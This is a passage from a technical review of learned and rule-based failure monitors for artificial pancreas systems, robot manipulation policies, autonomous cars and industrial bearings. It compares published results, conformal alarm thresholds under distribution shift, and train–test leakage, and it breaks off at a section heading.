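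A low robustness error doesn't show that a monitor is accurate, because a monitor that never gave an alarm would have an error of zero. The penalised LSTM did give fewer alarms than the ordinary one on OpenAPS. Noise can also change verdicts for the better. On the UVA-Padova simulator, it raised the ordinary MLP's F1, probably by setting off extra alarms in a monitor that had been missing more than half of the hazards.

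The paper reports no noise test for the rules themselves, which may also be sensitive to sensor noise because most of them depend on whether glucose is rising or falling. If glucose rises by 2 mg/dL between readings and the sensor error is 10 mg/dL, the measured trend will often be wrong, and a rule that should apply will not. Averaging several readings would help but would delay the alarm.

### From warning to correction

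*KnowSafe*, from the same group, uses expert knowledge to correct the insulin dose as well as to predict hazards. It adds a two-hour glucose forecast to the half-hour one described earlier. If either forecast leaves the safe range, a planning algorithm searches for a path that returns glucose to the target before the predicted time of the hazard. The path is limited to changes that a body can make, such as a fall of at most 5 mg/dL or a rise of at most 3 mg/dL in five minutes. Another network, trained with a penalty for doses that contradict the experts' rules, converts the path into insulin doses.

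Without correction, 6,545 simulations had become hazardous. Zhou and colleagues reran them with each system and counted how many it returned to the target range.

| System | Where it uses expert knowledge | Hazards prevented |
|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | Forecasts, path and dose | 92.8% |
| KnowSafe without path planning | Forecasts and dose | 88.5% |
| Network that imitates a healthy controller | Nowhere | 85.4% |
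| KnowSafe's design without expert knowledge | Nowhere | 52.7% |
| Rules alone | Throughout | 50.9% |
| Mathematical model of the patient | Equations for glucose | 21.1% |

The paper's summary reports that KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for rules and 52.7% for data alone, but it leaves out the other data-only system, which prevented 85.4%. Of the 11,095 runs that would have been harmless, however, that system intervened in 96.9% and caused hazards in 21.3%. That is roughly 2,400 new hazards, compared with about 5,600 prevented. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of the harmless runs and caused no hazards.

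The rules score low mainly because a rule can correct by prescribing more insulin but can't specify how much. The wrong amount may leave the patient in danger even when the alarm was right.

Comparing KnowSafe with a version without expert knowledge comes closer to isolating the experts' contribution than the 2021 study did, because both versions use the same kinds of networks and data. But the knowledge enters in three places, and it had little effect on prediction. Without it, the F1 of the half-hour forecasts was 0.015 lower on the OpenAPS simulator and 0.042 lower on UVA-Padova. It had a much larger effect on planning. On the OpenAPS simulator, 89.4% of the paths from KnowSafe's planner respected the safety limits, compared with 6.4% from the ordinary planner. Most of the 40-point difference in prevented hazards therefore probably came from the steps after prediction.

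A limit on how fast glucose can change should hold whether or not the controller is faulty, so there is good reason to expect such knowledge to remain useful when operation shifts from fault-free to faulty. The experiment did not test this, because every run contained an injected fault. The 6,545 hazardous and 11,095 harmless runs add up to 17,640, the group's full set of simulations with injected faults.

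### Learning whole rules from failures

If experts cannot write a complete set of rules, an algorithm might find the missing ones. A 2019 version of TeLEx by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues learns a formula's structure as well as its limits, by building complex formulas from simpler ones. Like the original, it uses only examples that satisfy the formula.

*Interpretable Early Failure Detection via Machine Learning and Trace Checking-based Monitoring* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns STL formulas directly from recordings labelled by whether the system eventually failed. The method generates candidate formulas, recombines and alters the better ones over many rounds, and keeps those that meet set standards of quality. It can start with formulas supplied by experts or with none.

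The main obstacle is the number of formulas to check. The classical way to monitor an STL formula is to build a machine, but its number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. If a formula of n symbols needed 2^(2^n) states, one with five symbols would need about 4 billion. Brunello and colleagues avoid this by using formulas that refer only to the past, and they prove that checking such a formula against the recording so far gives the same verdict. The work is then proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the recording, and a graphics processor can check many formulas at once.

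One of their examples is the formula "at some point so far, x was at least 3 and x + y was at least 6". Suppose x takes the values 0, 2, −3 and 5 while y takes 0, 4, 0 and 1. At each step, the smaller of the two margins, x − 3 and x + y − 6, is −6, −1, −9 and 0, so the largest of these values so far is −6, −1, −1 and 0. This maximum reaches zero at the fourth reading, so the formula holds and the monitor gives an alarm that no later reading can cancel.

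The method improved on earlier ones by 2% to 10% on several measures and public datasets. It eases the problem of incomplete rules, but loses some features that might protect expert rules from a shift. It learns the quantities, directions and structure from data, as a decision tree does, and needs both failing and healthy recordings. If most failures in the training data came from injected faults, the algorithm could learn a formula such as "the insulin rate has been at its maximum for an hour", which would miss hazards that arise in other ways. An expert reading that formula could recognise the problem and delete or replace the formula, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights.

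## Robot experiments with and without examples of failure

Researchers in robot manipulation disagree about whether to train failure detectors on recorded failures. Some argue that an arm stacking blocks or folding a towel can fail in countless ways, so a classifier trained on recorded failures will miss new kinds. They prefer a one-class detector trained only on successful runs. Others object that a general-purpose robot constantly receives new tasks, and that a one-class detector would wrongly classify each of them as a failure.

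In these experiments, a failure means that the robot did not complete its task. This can happen without a faulty component, and a dropped block is rarely hazardous. The changes between training and testing are mostly to the task, the objects or the control software. The experiments test whether examples of failure help a detector work under new conditions, but none repeats the change from faulty to fault-free data that roughly halved the pancreas classifiers' F1.

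### Learning from successful runs

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* for using successful runs alone. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot had to put a square nut on a peg. In different runs, the same control program, or policy, dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted at various angles, or never picked it up. Such policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, which are normally successful, so the developer already has examples of success but would have to collect examples of failure separately.

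Their detector, FAIL-Detect, first gives each moment a score for how unfamiliar it is. The best of the scores they tried, logpZO, uses a neural network that learns from successful runs to turn an observation O (camera features and the robot's own position) into random noise Z. In training, the network receives points on the straight line from O to Z and learns the direction and length of that line:

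f(O + s(Z − O), s) ≈ Z − O, for s between 0 and 1

In use, the detector takes one step from a new observation and computes the squared length of the result:

score = ‖O + f(O, 0)‖²

If the observation is familiar, the result should look like ordinary noise and the score should be low. The network's step is likely to be wrong for an unfamiliar observation, which tends to raise the score. If training pairs each observation with independent noise, the score in effect measures the network's error in copying the observation. The noise averages zero, so the best output at s = 0 is −O, and a perfect network would score zero on every familiar observation. logpZO is therefore closely related to the monitors that compress and rebuild camera images.

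The second stage sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using only held-out successful runs. The threshold varies over time because some parts of a task produce higher scores than others, even in successful runs.

1. Divide the successful runs into two groups. From the first group, compute the average score μ(t) at each time step and a measure of spread, s(t).
2. For each run in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds the average at any step, in units of s(t).
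3. Choose h so that a share 1 − α of these largest excesses lie below it.
4. During operation, raise an alarm when the score exceeds μ(t) + h × s(t).

Xu and colleagues set α to 5%, so a new successful run under the same conditions should cause a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Suppose the second group has 19 runs and h is the largest of their excesses. A new run is as likely as any other to have the largest excess of all 20, so it has a one in 20 chance of crossing the threshold. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

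### How well successes alone worked

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, including passing a hammer between two arms, and on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the camera 10 cm during a run, crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or used a green towel when the robot had trained with white and grey ones. They compared several learned scores with two existing methods, STAC and PCA-kmeans. STAC draws 256 possible action sequences at every step and checks whether successive plans agree. PCA-kmeans measures how far an observation lies from clusters of training observations.

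They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that set off no alarm. With the best score chosen separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who had to choose one score in advance would get lower accuracy. The most consistent score, logpZO, ranked among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 real ones. It was also fast, taking 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task, compared with 1.45 for STAC.

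The thresholds were less reliable. Those calibrated under normal conditions still worked in simulation after the camera moved, but on the real robots with a crumpled or green towel, they sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting those runs first.

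These experiments show that a detector can find failures without being trained on any. They did not include a classifier trained on failures, so they do not show that the detector finds more failures than such a classifier would.

### Tasks the detector has not met

*SAFE* (2025) argues the opposite position for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A single model handles many tasks, but it may succeed 80% to 90% of the time on tasks from its training and only 30% to 60% of the time on new ones, where a failure detector would be most useful. Recording successful runs of every possible task in advance is impractical.

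The SAFE detector uses a small neural network to compute a failure score from the model's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer just before it chooses a movement. One version, SAFE-MLP, rates each step between 0 and 1 and adds up the ratings. The other, SAFE-LSTM, processes the features in sequence and keeps a single score between 0 and 1. Both learn from successful and failed runs. The labels apply to whole runs, so every step of a failed run counts as a failure, including the ordinary steps before anything went wrong. The 2021 pancreas study labelled its data in much the same way.

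The researchers trained the detectors on some tasks and tested them on both new runs of those tasks and held-out tasks. They held out three of ten tasks in LIBERO, one of the two simulators, and three of 13 on the real robot, where each task had 30 successes and 30 failures. LIBERO ended a run as soon as the robot succeeded but let failures continue to the time limit, so a detector could have scored perfectly just by counting steps. The researchers removed this cue by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one.

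The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The simulation columns average four combinations of model and simulator.

| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |
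| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.755 | 0.539 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of examples, allowing for the cloud's shape. On new tasks in simulation, it lost 0.128 and logpZO lost 0.087, while the two SAFE detectors lost 0.034 and 0.052.

logpZO and Mahalanobis distance also had failure examples here, so this result does not show that failure examples are better than one-class detection. The researchers fitted each method once to successes and once to failures and used the difference as the score. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same examples. Directly learning the boundary between success and failure carried over to new simulated tasks better than modelling each outcome separately. *SAFE* argues that a detector trained on successes alone mistakes new tasks for failures, but it did not test this, because none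 of its learned detectors was trained that way.

Results also vary considerably around the averages. In one combination, Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.884 to 0.528, but its scores had a standard deviation of 0.32 across three random choices of held-out task. In another, logpZO scored higher than SAFE-MLP on both familiar tasks (0.915 against 0.901) and new ones (0.831 against 0.804).

On the real robot, every detector did poorly on new tasks. SAFE-MLP's score fell by 0.226 and logpZO's by only 0.122, but logpZO had started not far above chance. SAFE-MLP kept 39% of its advantage over chance, while logpZO kept 16%. The paper's explanation is that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. Failure examples still helped, but a supervised detector lost most of its advantage over chance in the setting closest to actual use.

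In simulation, methods that sample ten possible actions at each step and measure how much they disagree performed almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. The method that did best on familiar tasks scored 0.713 on those and 0.708 on new ones. Such a method fits almost nothing to the training tasks, so its score drops little when the tasks change, but it also starts from a lower score. The extra sampling made two of the robot models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower, and the researchers did not test it on the real robot.

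FAIL-Detect and SAFE solve different problems, which partly settles the dispute. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, each policy did one task and the detector had learned what success at that task looks like, so an unexpected observation was a fairly good sign of trouble. When the task is new, observations are unexpected from the first step, whether or not the robot is doing well.

In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare SAFE on familiar tasks with FAIL-Detect and another success-only method, both close to their original form. They split the runs at random, so the same tasks could appear in training and testing. On real robots, one of the success-only methods beat both versions of SAFE in three of four settings. On simulated household tasks that averaged more than 8,500 steps, SAFE-LSTM had an ROC area of 0.72 and the better success-only method had 0.65. Neither approach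 is consistently ahead on familiar tasks.

### Requiring two signs of trouble

One-class detection may be weak because it treats novelty as failure, so a detector could wait for a second sign before raising an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a detector, FIPER, which still learns only from successes. It raises an alarm when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

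FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its output on observations from successful runs. The second network's error is small on familiar observations and large on others. FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many possible action sequences and computing their entropy, which is low when the samples form a few tight clusters. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may produce two very different plans that are both good. FIPER adds up both measures over a short window so that one odd moment does not set off the alarm.

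Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. The tests included altered block sizes, target positions and starting positions. In one task, pushing a T-shaped object into place, detecting failures by unfamiliarity alone had an accuracy of 0.55 and raised alarms on average 2% of the way into a run, as critics of one-class detection would predict. FIPER scored 0.71 on that task, as did uncertainty alone.

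Römer and colleagues also tested what happens when either sign is enough.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Constant, conformal | 59% | 87% |
| Both signs | Set separately for each step | 91% | 65% |
| Either sign | Constant, conformal | 93% | 43% |
| Either sign | Set separately for each step | 100% | 5% |

The 0.78 comes from the second row, where about a third of successful runs set off a false alarm. The conformal guarantee does not cover the threshold used there, which limits false alarms at each step, because a run has many steps and so many chances to cross it. The guarantee was also weak on the real tasks, which had ten successful runs for calibration. By the counting argument above, ten runs cannot support a false-alarm limit below one in 11, or about 9%, and nearly all the limits the researchers tested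 were stricter.

They also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so all the scores may be somewhat too high. Each policy did only one task, so FIPER has not yet been tested on a change of task, which SAFE was designed to handle.

### From one policy to another

The detector in *Foresight* uses a world model, a network that predicts what the camera should record next if the robot carries out its planned actions. A second network, trained on both successes and failures, estimates the chance of failure from the sequence of predictions. Because the detector does not use the policy's internal features, Zhang and colleagues could train it on one policy's runs and test it on another's.

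| Policy in training | Policy in testing | ROC area | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| π0-FAST | OpenVLA | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The first four rows come from real robots and the last from simulation. A detector trained on π0.5 worked as well on ACT as one trained on ACT itself, which had an ROC area of 0.93. A detector trained on ACT was barely better than chance on π0.5, while one trained on π0.5's own runs had an area of 0.87.

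Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 behaves in more varied ways than ACT. Told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, ACT may miss the lion and fail. If π0.5 misses the lion, it may pick up the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT has had no examples of such a recovery and may classify it as a failure. The theoretical bound of Ben-David and colleagues is the same in both directions, but here the result depended almost entirely on which policy supplied the training data. A detector trained on a narrow set of runs transferred poorly to a policy with a wider range of behaviour, even though the training data contained failures.

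The ROC area in the last row looks too low, because with one fixed threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would require an ROC area of at least 0.80. Both figures can be correct only because the alarm threshold varied over time, while the ROC area was calculated from each run's highest score. The researchers also report the balanced accuracy for whichever α gave the best result, so the ROC area is the safer guide to transfer.

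### Detectors that learned from staged failures

The strongest support for the claim that failure classifiers miss new failures comes from a different kind of detector. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. Each model classified finished attempts as successes or failures. Five of the models had been trained specifically to detect robot failures.

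The best model, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. All five specialists scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. They also scored below the models their developers started from, so the extra training on failures reduced their accuracy on this wider collection.

Guardian, the best of the specialist models, scored 0.85 on one source, higher than any other model. Guardian's own developers had created the failures in that source by editing successful recordings so that the arm took the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. Guardian averaged 0.63 over all sources and scored 0.50 on one set of real attempts with unstaged failures. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector can do well on constructed failures by recognising traces of the construction. The same could happen with faults injected into a pancreas simulation.

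This evidence is a limited guide to live monitoring because the models judged complete recordings and did not have to give a warning in time. Two of the specialists answered "failure" for almost every recording, which may reflect how their developers trained them more than any general drawback of training on failure examples.

Detectors that use a robot model's internal features can also lose accuracy after smaller changes. Navasardyan and colleagues cite SAFECAST, a 2026 paper by Rajaprakash and colleagues, as evidence that clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions each reduce accuracy. Training on deliberately varied examples recovered some of the lost accuracy.

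### When the threshold no longer fits

A conformal threshold depends on past and new runs being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. This is why each run in the argument with 20 runs had an equal chance of having the largest excess. If a green towel raises the score of every new run, the new run has the largest excess more than one time in 20, and in the worst case every time. SAFE's thresholds came from familiar tasks, and on new tasks the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of five settings.

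Robust conformal prediction allows for some shift by widening the safety margin. The developer chooses a maximum distance ε between the old and new distributions, and the guarantee holds if the real distance is smaller. The chosen ε must be below the permitted error rate α, and a larger ε requires more calibration data.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the size of the shift. It adjusts the error rate it aims for after each step:

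α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − e(t))

Here e(t) is 1 if the latest prediction fell outside its margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α(t) adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and a correct prediction raises α(t) by 0.0005. Nine correct predictions cancel one error, so in the long run about 10% of predictions are wrong, regardless of the data.

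Lin and colleagues compared these methods on simulated cars. Their monitor uses a neural network to forecast the car's next five positions, rather than classifying situations as safe or unsafe. A fixed rule then computes how much the car's distance from any obstacle will exceed a required minimum. The monitor raises an alarm if this excess is smaller than a margin C, which conformal prediction sets from past forecasting errors. Conformal prediction protects against missed hazards here, whereas it limits false alarms in the robot detectors. A wider margin means more alarms.

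In one experiment, a small car drove through hallways using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The forecasting network learned from normal driving, and the researchers then removed five of the 21 beams or added noise to the measurements. Because these are sensor faults, this experiment covers the change from fault-free to faulty operation, although the monitor always received the car's exact position. In the other experiment, the change was in traffic, from one other car on the track to as many as five. Each cell gives recall and then precision.

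| Margin | Five beams missing | Noisy lidar | Up to five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.97 | 0.82, 0.71 |
| Conformal | 0.56, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45, 0.87 | 0.63, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.61 | 0.97, 0.54 |
| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 0.94, 0.76 | 0.98, 0.79 | 0.98, 0.59 |

Without a margin, the monitor missed about half of the hazards when beams were missing. Its recall on normal driving was also low, at 0.40, but varied so much between trials that it gives little indication of how much the fault affected recall. The average forecast error clearly rose, from 0.052 on normal driving to 0.103 with missing beams.

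The robust method had the lowest recall in all three conditions. Lin and colleagues estimate that the shifts exceeded the ε they had chosen, and even exceeded α, so no permissible ε would have kept the guarantee at 90%.

Adaptive margins raised recall to 0.96 or more in two conditions but caused many more false alarms. With missing beams, they achieved no higher recall than ordinary conformal margins, whereas retraining raised recall from 0.56 to 0.94. The researchers collected cases of badly wrong forecasts from the new conditions, trained additional networks on them, and had the monitor select the network that best matched the current situation. Most of the improvement therefore came from new data about faulty operation, as it did when Zhou and colleagues learned the thresholds of their expert rules from faulty recordings.

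The adaptive guarantee is also an average over time. With the settings above, up to 10% + 21/T of predictions can be wrong after T steps. For the small car's longest runs, which lasted 200 steps, the limit would be about 20%, and the errors could all occur just after a fault begins.

The adjustment works only if the monitor soon gets feedback on whether its last prediction was right. The car's monitor gets this five steps later, when it can compare the forecast with the car's actual path. A robot failure detector normally gets it only at the end of the task. An insulin monitor could check its glucose forecasts within the hour, but if it has changed the dose in the meantime, it can't observe what would have happened without the change.

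## Recorded data from patients and industrial machines

Zhou and colleagues also tested their pancreas monitors on recordings of real patients, because a simulated night without food or exercise represents life with diabetes poorly. The recordings came from a six-month clinical trial in which 168 people aged 14 to 71 used a commercial artificial pancreas, the t:slim X2 pump with Control-IQ software. Each person contributed 180 days with 150 readings a day, for a total of more than 4.5 million readings. The expert rules with learned thresholds had an F1 of 0.86, and the neural networks trained with a penalty for contradicting the rules had an F1 of 0.85.

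### The clinical trial

The researchers learned the thresholds and network weights from 80% of each patient's days and tested them on the other 20%, so the patient, the pump and the treatment stayed the same between training and testing. Both sets of data came from ordinary operation. Nobody injected faults during the trial, and the labels do not mark any real fault, such as a blocked tube, that may have occurred.

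This test is useful because the monitors had to handle realistic conditions, including meals, exercise and real sensors. The rules' F1 was only about 0.1 below the 0.96 they reached on simulated faults. But the test can't show whether the classifiers' fall of at least 48.9% would occur in real patients. It also can't show whether rules outperform ordinary classifiers, because Zhou and colleagues report no result for an ordinary classifier on these recordings.

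The monitors also predicted 99.5% of the serious events, defined as at least 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL or at least two hours above 300 mg/dL. Glucose usually takes time to reach these levels, so a monitor has many chances to raise at least one alarm. The study does not report the number of false alarms. If recall over individual readings was also 99.5%, an F1 of 0.86 implies a precision of about 76%, or roughly one false alarm for every three correct ones.

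Control-IQ adjusted the insulin throughout the trial, so an alarm may count as false only because the software reacted to the same danger in time. Testing whether an alarm would have helped the patient requires a simulator or a new trial.

### Fault classifiers for bearings

Recordings that combine known faults with a change of conditions come mostly from industrial machines, especially from rolling bearings, which hold a turning shaft in place. A bearing has an inner and an outer ring with balls or rollers between them. A pit or crack in one part causes a small impact each time another part rolls over it, and a vibration sensor on the housing detects these impacts. Researchers cut the recording into short windows and train a classifier to identify which part, if any, is damaged.

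The bearing labels mark the fault itself, whereas the pancreas labels mark the hazard that may follow. The training and test data usually both include healthy and damaged bearings, but differ in speed, load or machine. These experiments therefore measure how well a fault classifier works under new operating conditions, and do not test a move from faulty to fault-free data or the reverse.

### Leakage between training and test recordings

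A classifier can score much higher on new windows from bearings it was trained on than on windows from new bearings. Every bearing vibrates in its own way because of small differences in manufacture and mounting. If windows from one damaged bearing are in both the training set and the test set, a classifier can label the test windows correctly by recognising the bearing, without learning what damage looks like. This is a form of leakage, in which the training and test data share a clue that will be missing in real use.

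Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, first demonstrated the effect on synthetic data for 48 bearings, half of them damaged. Each example had three noisy features that indicated damage and 48 that identified the bearing. A classifier using only the three damage features can reach at most 90.3% accuracy. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, exceeded this limit on new examples from the training bearings, which was possible only because it also used the features that identified each bearing. On new bearings, a shallow decision tree was more accurate than logistic regression once the training set contained four or more bearings.

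They then used recordings from Paderborn University, where each bearing had run under four combinations of speed and load. They trained a neural network on some of the bearings, then changed only the test recordings. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over fault types. The envelope spectrum is a processed form of the signal that shows how often impacts repeat.

| Test recordings | Raw vibration | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
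|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Training bearings, new speed or load | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Training bearings, same speed and load, new recording | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training bearings, last part of the same recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network scored 0.08 to 0.12 lower at a new speed or load, and 0.23 to 0.44 lower on new bearings, than on a new recording of the same bearing under the same conditions. The gap between the effects of new operating conditions and new bearings was wider on the popular dataset from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). A network trained on one recording per fault type scored almost exactly 1.00 on the same bearings at other loads, but about 0.64 on other bearings.

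Leakage can make a later drop in score look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a developer shuffles the windows, gets a score of 1.00 from the frequency spectrum, and later gets 0.61 in a customer's plant. The network would also have scored 0.61 on new bearings in the developer's laboratory, so the developer could wrongly blame the plant for the drop. If the test at a new speed reuses the training bearings, the score falls only to 0.92, and the classifier seems more robust than it is.

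The pancreas study may have the first kind of problem, because its cross-validation included near-duplicate runs. Part of the 48.9% would then be accuracy the classifiers never had on unfamiliar runs. A monitor with 12 adjustable numbers can memorise much less about the runs, so leakage would have inflated its starting score, and therefore its apparent loss, less than the classifiers'.

Clean splits are rare in research on bearings. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one gave no details. All 17 papers with a known split reported scores of 97% or more. A few studies that did separate the Paderborn bearings also reported high accuracy, including 98.3% in the dataset's original paper, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results.

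Classifiers can still rely on misleading cues when the training and test sets are properly separated. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) describe errors in their own earlier work on the CWRU data. They had shuffled overlapping windows, so near-copies appeared in both sets. Two of their four classes were the same inner-ring fault, recorded at 12,000 and 48,000 samples per second. The healthy recordings also had the higher rate and most of the faulty ones had the lower, so a classifier could have separated many of them by sampling rate alone.

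### New speeds, loads and machines

The widest recent test, *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers ten public bearing datasets. The researchers built a classifier around a language model and gave it the vibration signal, images of the signal's frequencies, and a description of the bearing and its operating conditions. It classified each signal as healthy or as one of four types of fault. They tested it first on a random split of the data, then by holding out one speed and load at a time, and then by holding out one whole dataset at a time.

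| Test data | Correct diagnosis | Correct on fault or no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Unseen speed or load (26 tests) | 54–100% | 59–100% |
| Unseen machine (10 tests) | 20–63% | 63–91% |

The classifier was more than 80% accurate in 17 of the 26 tests with a new speed or load. Zou and colleagues attribute the weak results to speeds and loads at the edge of the training range, where new resonances can change the vibration. This explanation fits only some of their results. The lowest score, 54%, came at the middle of three speeds in one dataset, and a score of 57% came at 40 rotations per second in a dataset that runs from 20 to 80. The scores may also be too high, because a bearing in the test data can also appear in the training data under other conditions. In the Paderborn data, where the same bearings ran under every condition, the classifier scored 65%, 89%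 and 94%.

The tests on unseen machines don't have this leak, and the classifier did badly on them. Its diagnosis was right 40% of the time on average. It was better at telling healthy bearings from faulty ones, averaging 73% accuracy, but 71% of the samples in the pooled test set came from damaged bearings. Labeling every sample faulty would have done about as well, although the share of damaged bearings differs between datasets.

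On the dataset with the lowest score, accuracy rose from 20% to 96% after further training on labelled examples from the new machine, with five examples per fault type at each of up to three operating conditions. Zou and colleagues tested the classifier on the remaining samples from that dataset, which probably include windows from the same bearings, so some of the improvement may come from leakage between training and test data.

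How much accuracy is lost also depends heavily on the classifier. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues used the Jiangnan University dataset, one of the same ten, and held out the same three speeds. Their classifier averaged the outputs of two tree-based models and a logistic regression.

| Speed held out (rotations per minute) | Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 25% | 87% |
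| 800 | 27% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 67% |

Half of the windows in this dataset are healthy, so always answering "healthy" would be more accurate than the averaged classifier was at 1,000 rotations per minute. One likely reason for the difference between the two classifiers is their input. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues described each window by 12 simple statistics, such as its average energy, and a window covered at most about a third of a rotation. Zou and colleagues supplied the running speed and the frequencies at which a defect in that type of bearing should cause impacts. They also trained on nine other datasets, which may have helped as much. The two classifiers were least accurate at different speeds.

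At the held-out speed of 1,000 rotations per minute, logistic regression was 58% accurate, while the tree-based models were 30% to 41% accurate. This fits the idea that less flexible models lose less accuracy when the data shift, but there is only one recording per class at that speed.

Changes in load reduced accuracy less. On the CWRU data, the averaged classifier was 100% accurate at three of the four held-out loads and 92% accurate at the fourth. *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis* (2025) also suggests that load matters less than speed. However, the CWRU scores are weak evidence because the same bearings appear at every load, and the network of Vieira and colleagues scored almost perfectly on the same data without learning much about damage.

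Expert knowledge sometimes improved results on new bearings. In the main comparison by Vieira and colleagues, which used clean splits throughout, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) used features that included the expected impact frequencies. On the CWRU data, the random forest had an ROC area of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best neural network. On the Paderborn data, the random forest scored 0.70 and the network 0.80, but the network used the envelope spectrum, which is also a product of expert knowledge. With raw vibration, the network scored 0.55. Training on more bearings also improved results on both datasets, even when the researchers kept the total amount of training the same.

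### A new machine that has never failed

A plant that installs a new machine can record plenty of healthy operation but may wait years for a fault. In *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, Wang, Li and Shi (2026) reproduced this situation with two bearings of different types, which ran until they failed on the same test rig, at the same speed but under different loads. The old bearing supplied healthy and faulty recordings, while the new one supplied only eight seconds of healthy operation. The detector had to warn of the new bearing's failure in the following 32 seconds.

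Wang and colleagues adapted the detector by training it to represent vibrations using features that do not identify the bearing they came from, and by penalizing it for any sign of a fault alarm on the new bearing's healthy windows.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Adaptation without the penalty | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Adaptation with the penalty | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
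| Alarm at every window | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Without adaptation, the detector missed half of the faulty windows and gave no false alarms. About two thirds of the test windows were faulty, so an alarm that is always on (last row) has almost as high an F1 score as the best detector. Wang and colleagues give no score for the old bearing, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy the detector lost when the bearing changed.

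The penalty for a healthy window is −ln(1 − p), where p is the detector's estimated probability of a fault. An alarm sounds when p is at least 0.5, and the penalty is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69. It follows that

share of false alarms ≤ average penalty / ln 2

An average penalty of 0.07 would thus limit false alarms to about 10% of the healthy windows used in training. Wang and colleagues point out that no similar limit exists for missed faults, because healthy recordings contain no information about how the new bearing will behave when it fails. Consistent with this, the penalty removed nearly all the false alarms, but recall fell slightly. By their calculation, the penalty is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more than about half as much harm as a missed faulty window. It is probably not worthwhile for a patient whose glucose is falling.

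The experiment covers only one pair of bearings and one failure, so the exact scores mean little, but the asymmetry between false alarms and missed faults should hold more generally.

A developer with no fault recordings from any machine can still use a one-class detector. Sun and Fink (2025) warn in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* that a detector moved from one unit to another often gives many false alarms, because normal operation differs between units. Updating the detector as new data arrive can reduce these false alarms, but if a fault is already developing, the detector may learn to treat it as normal.

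### From the laboratory to the plant

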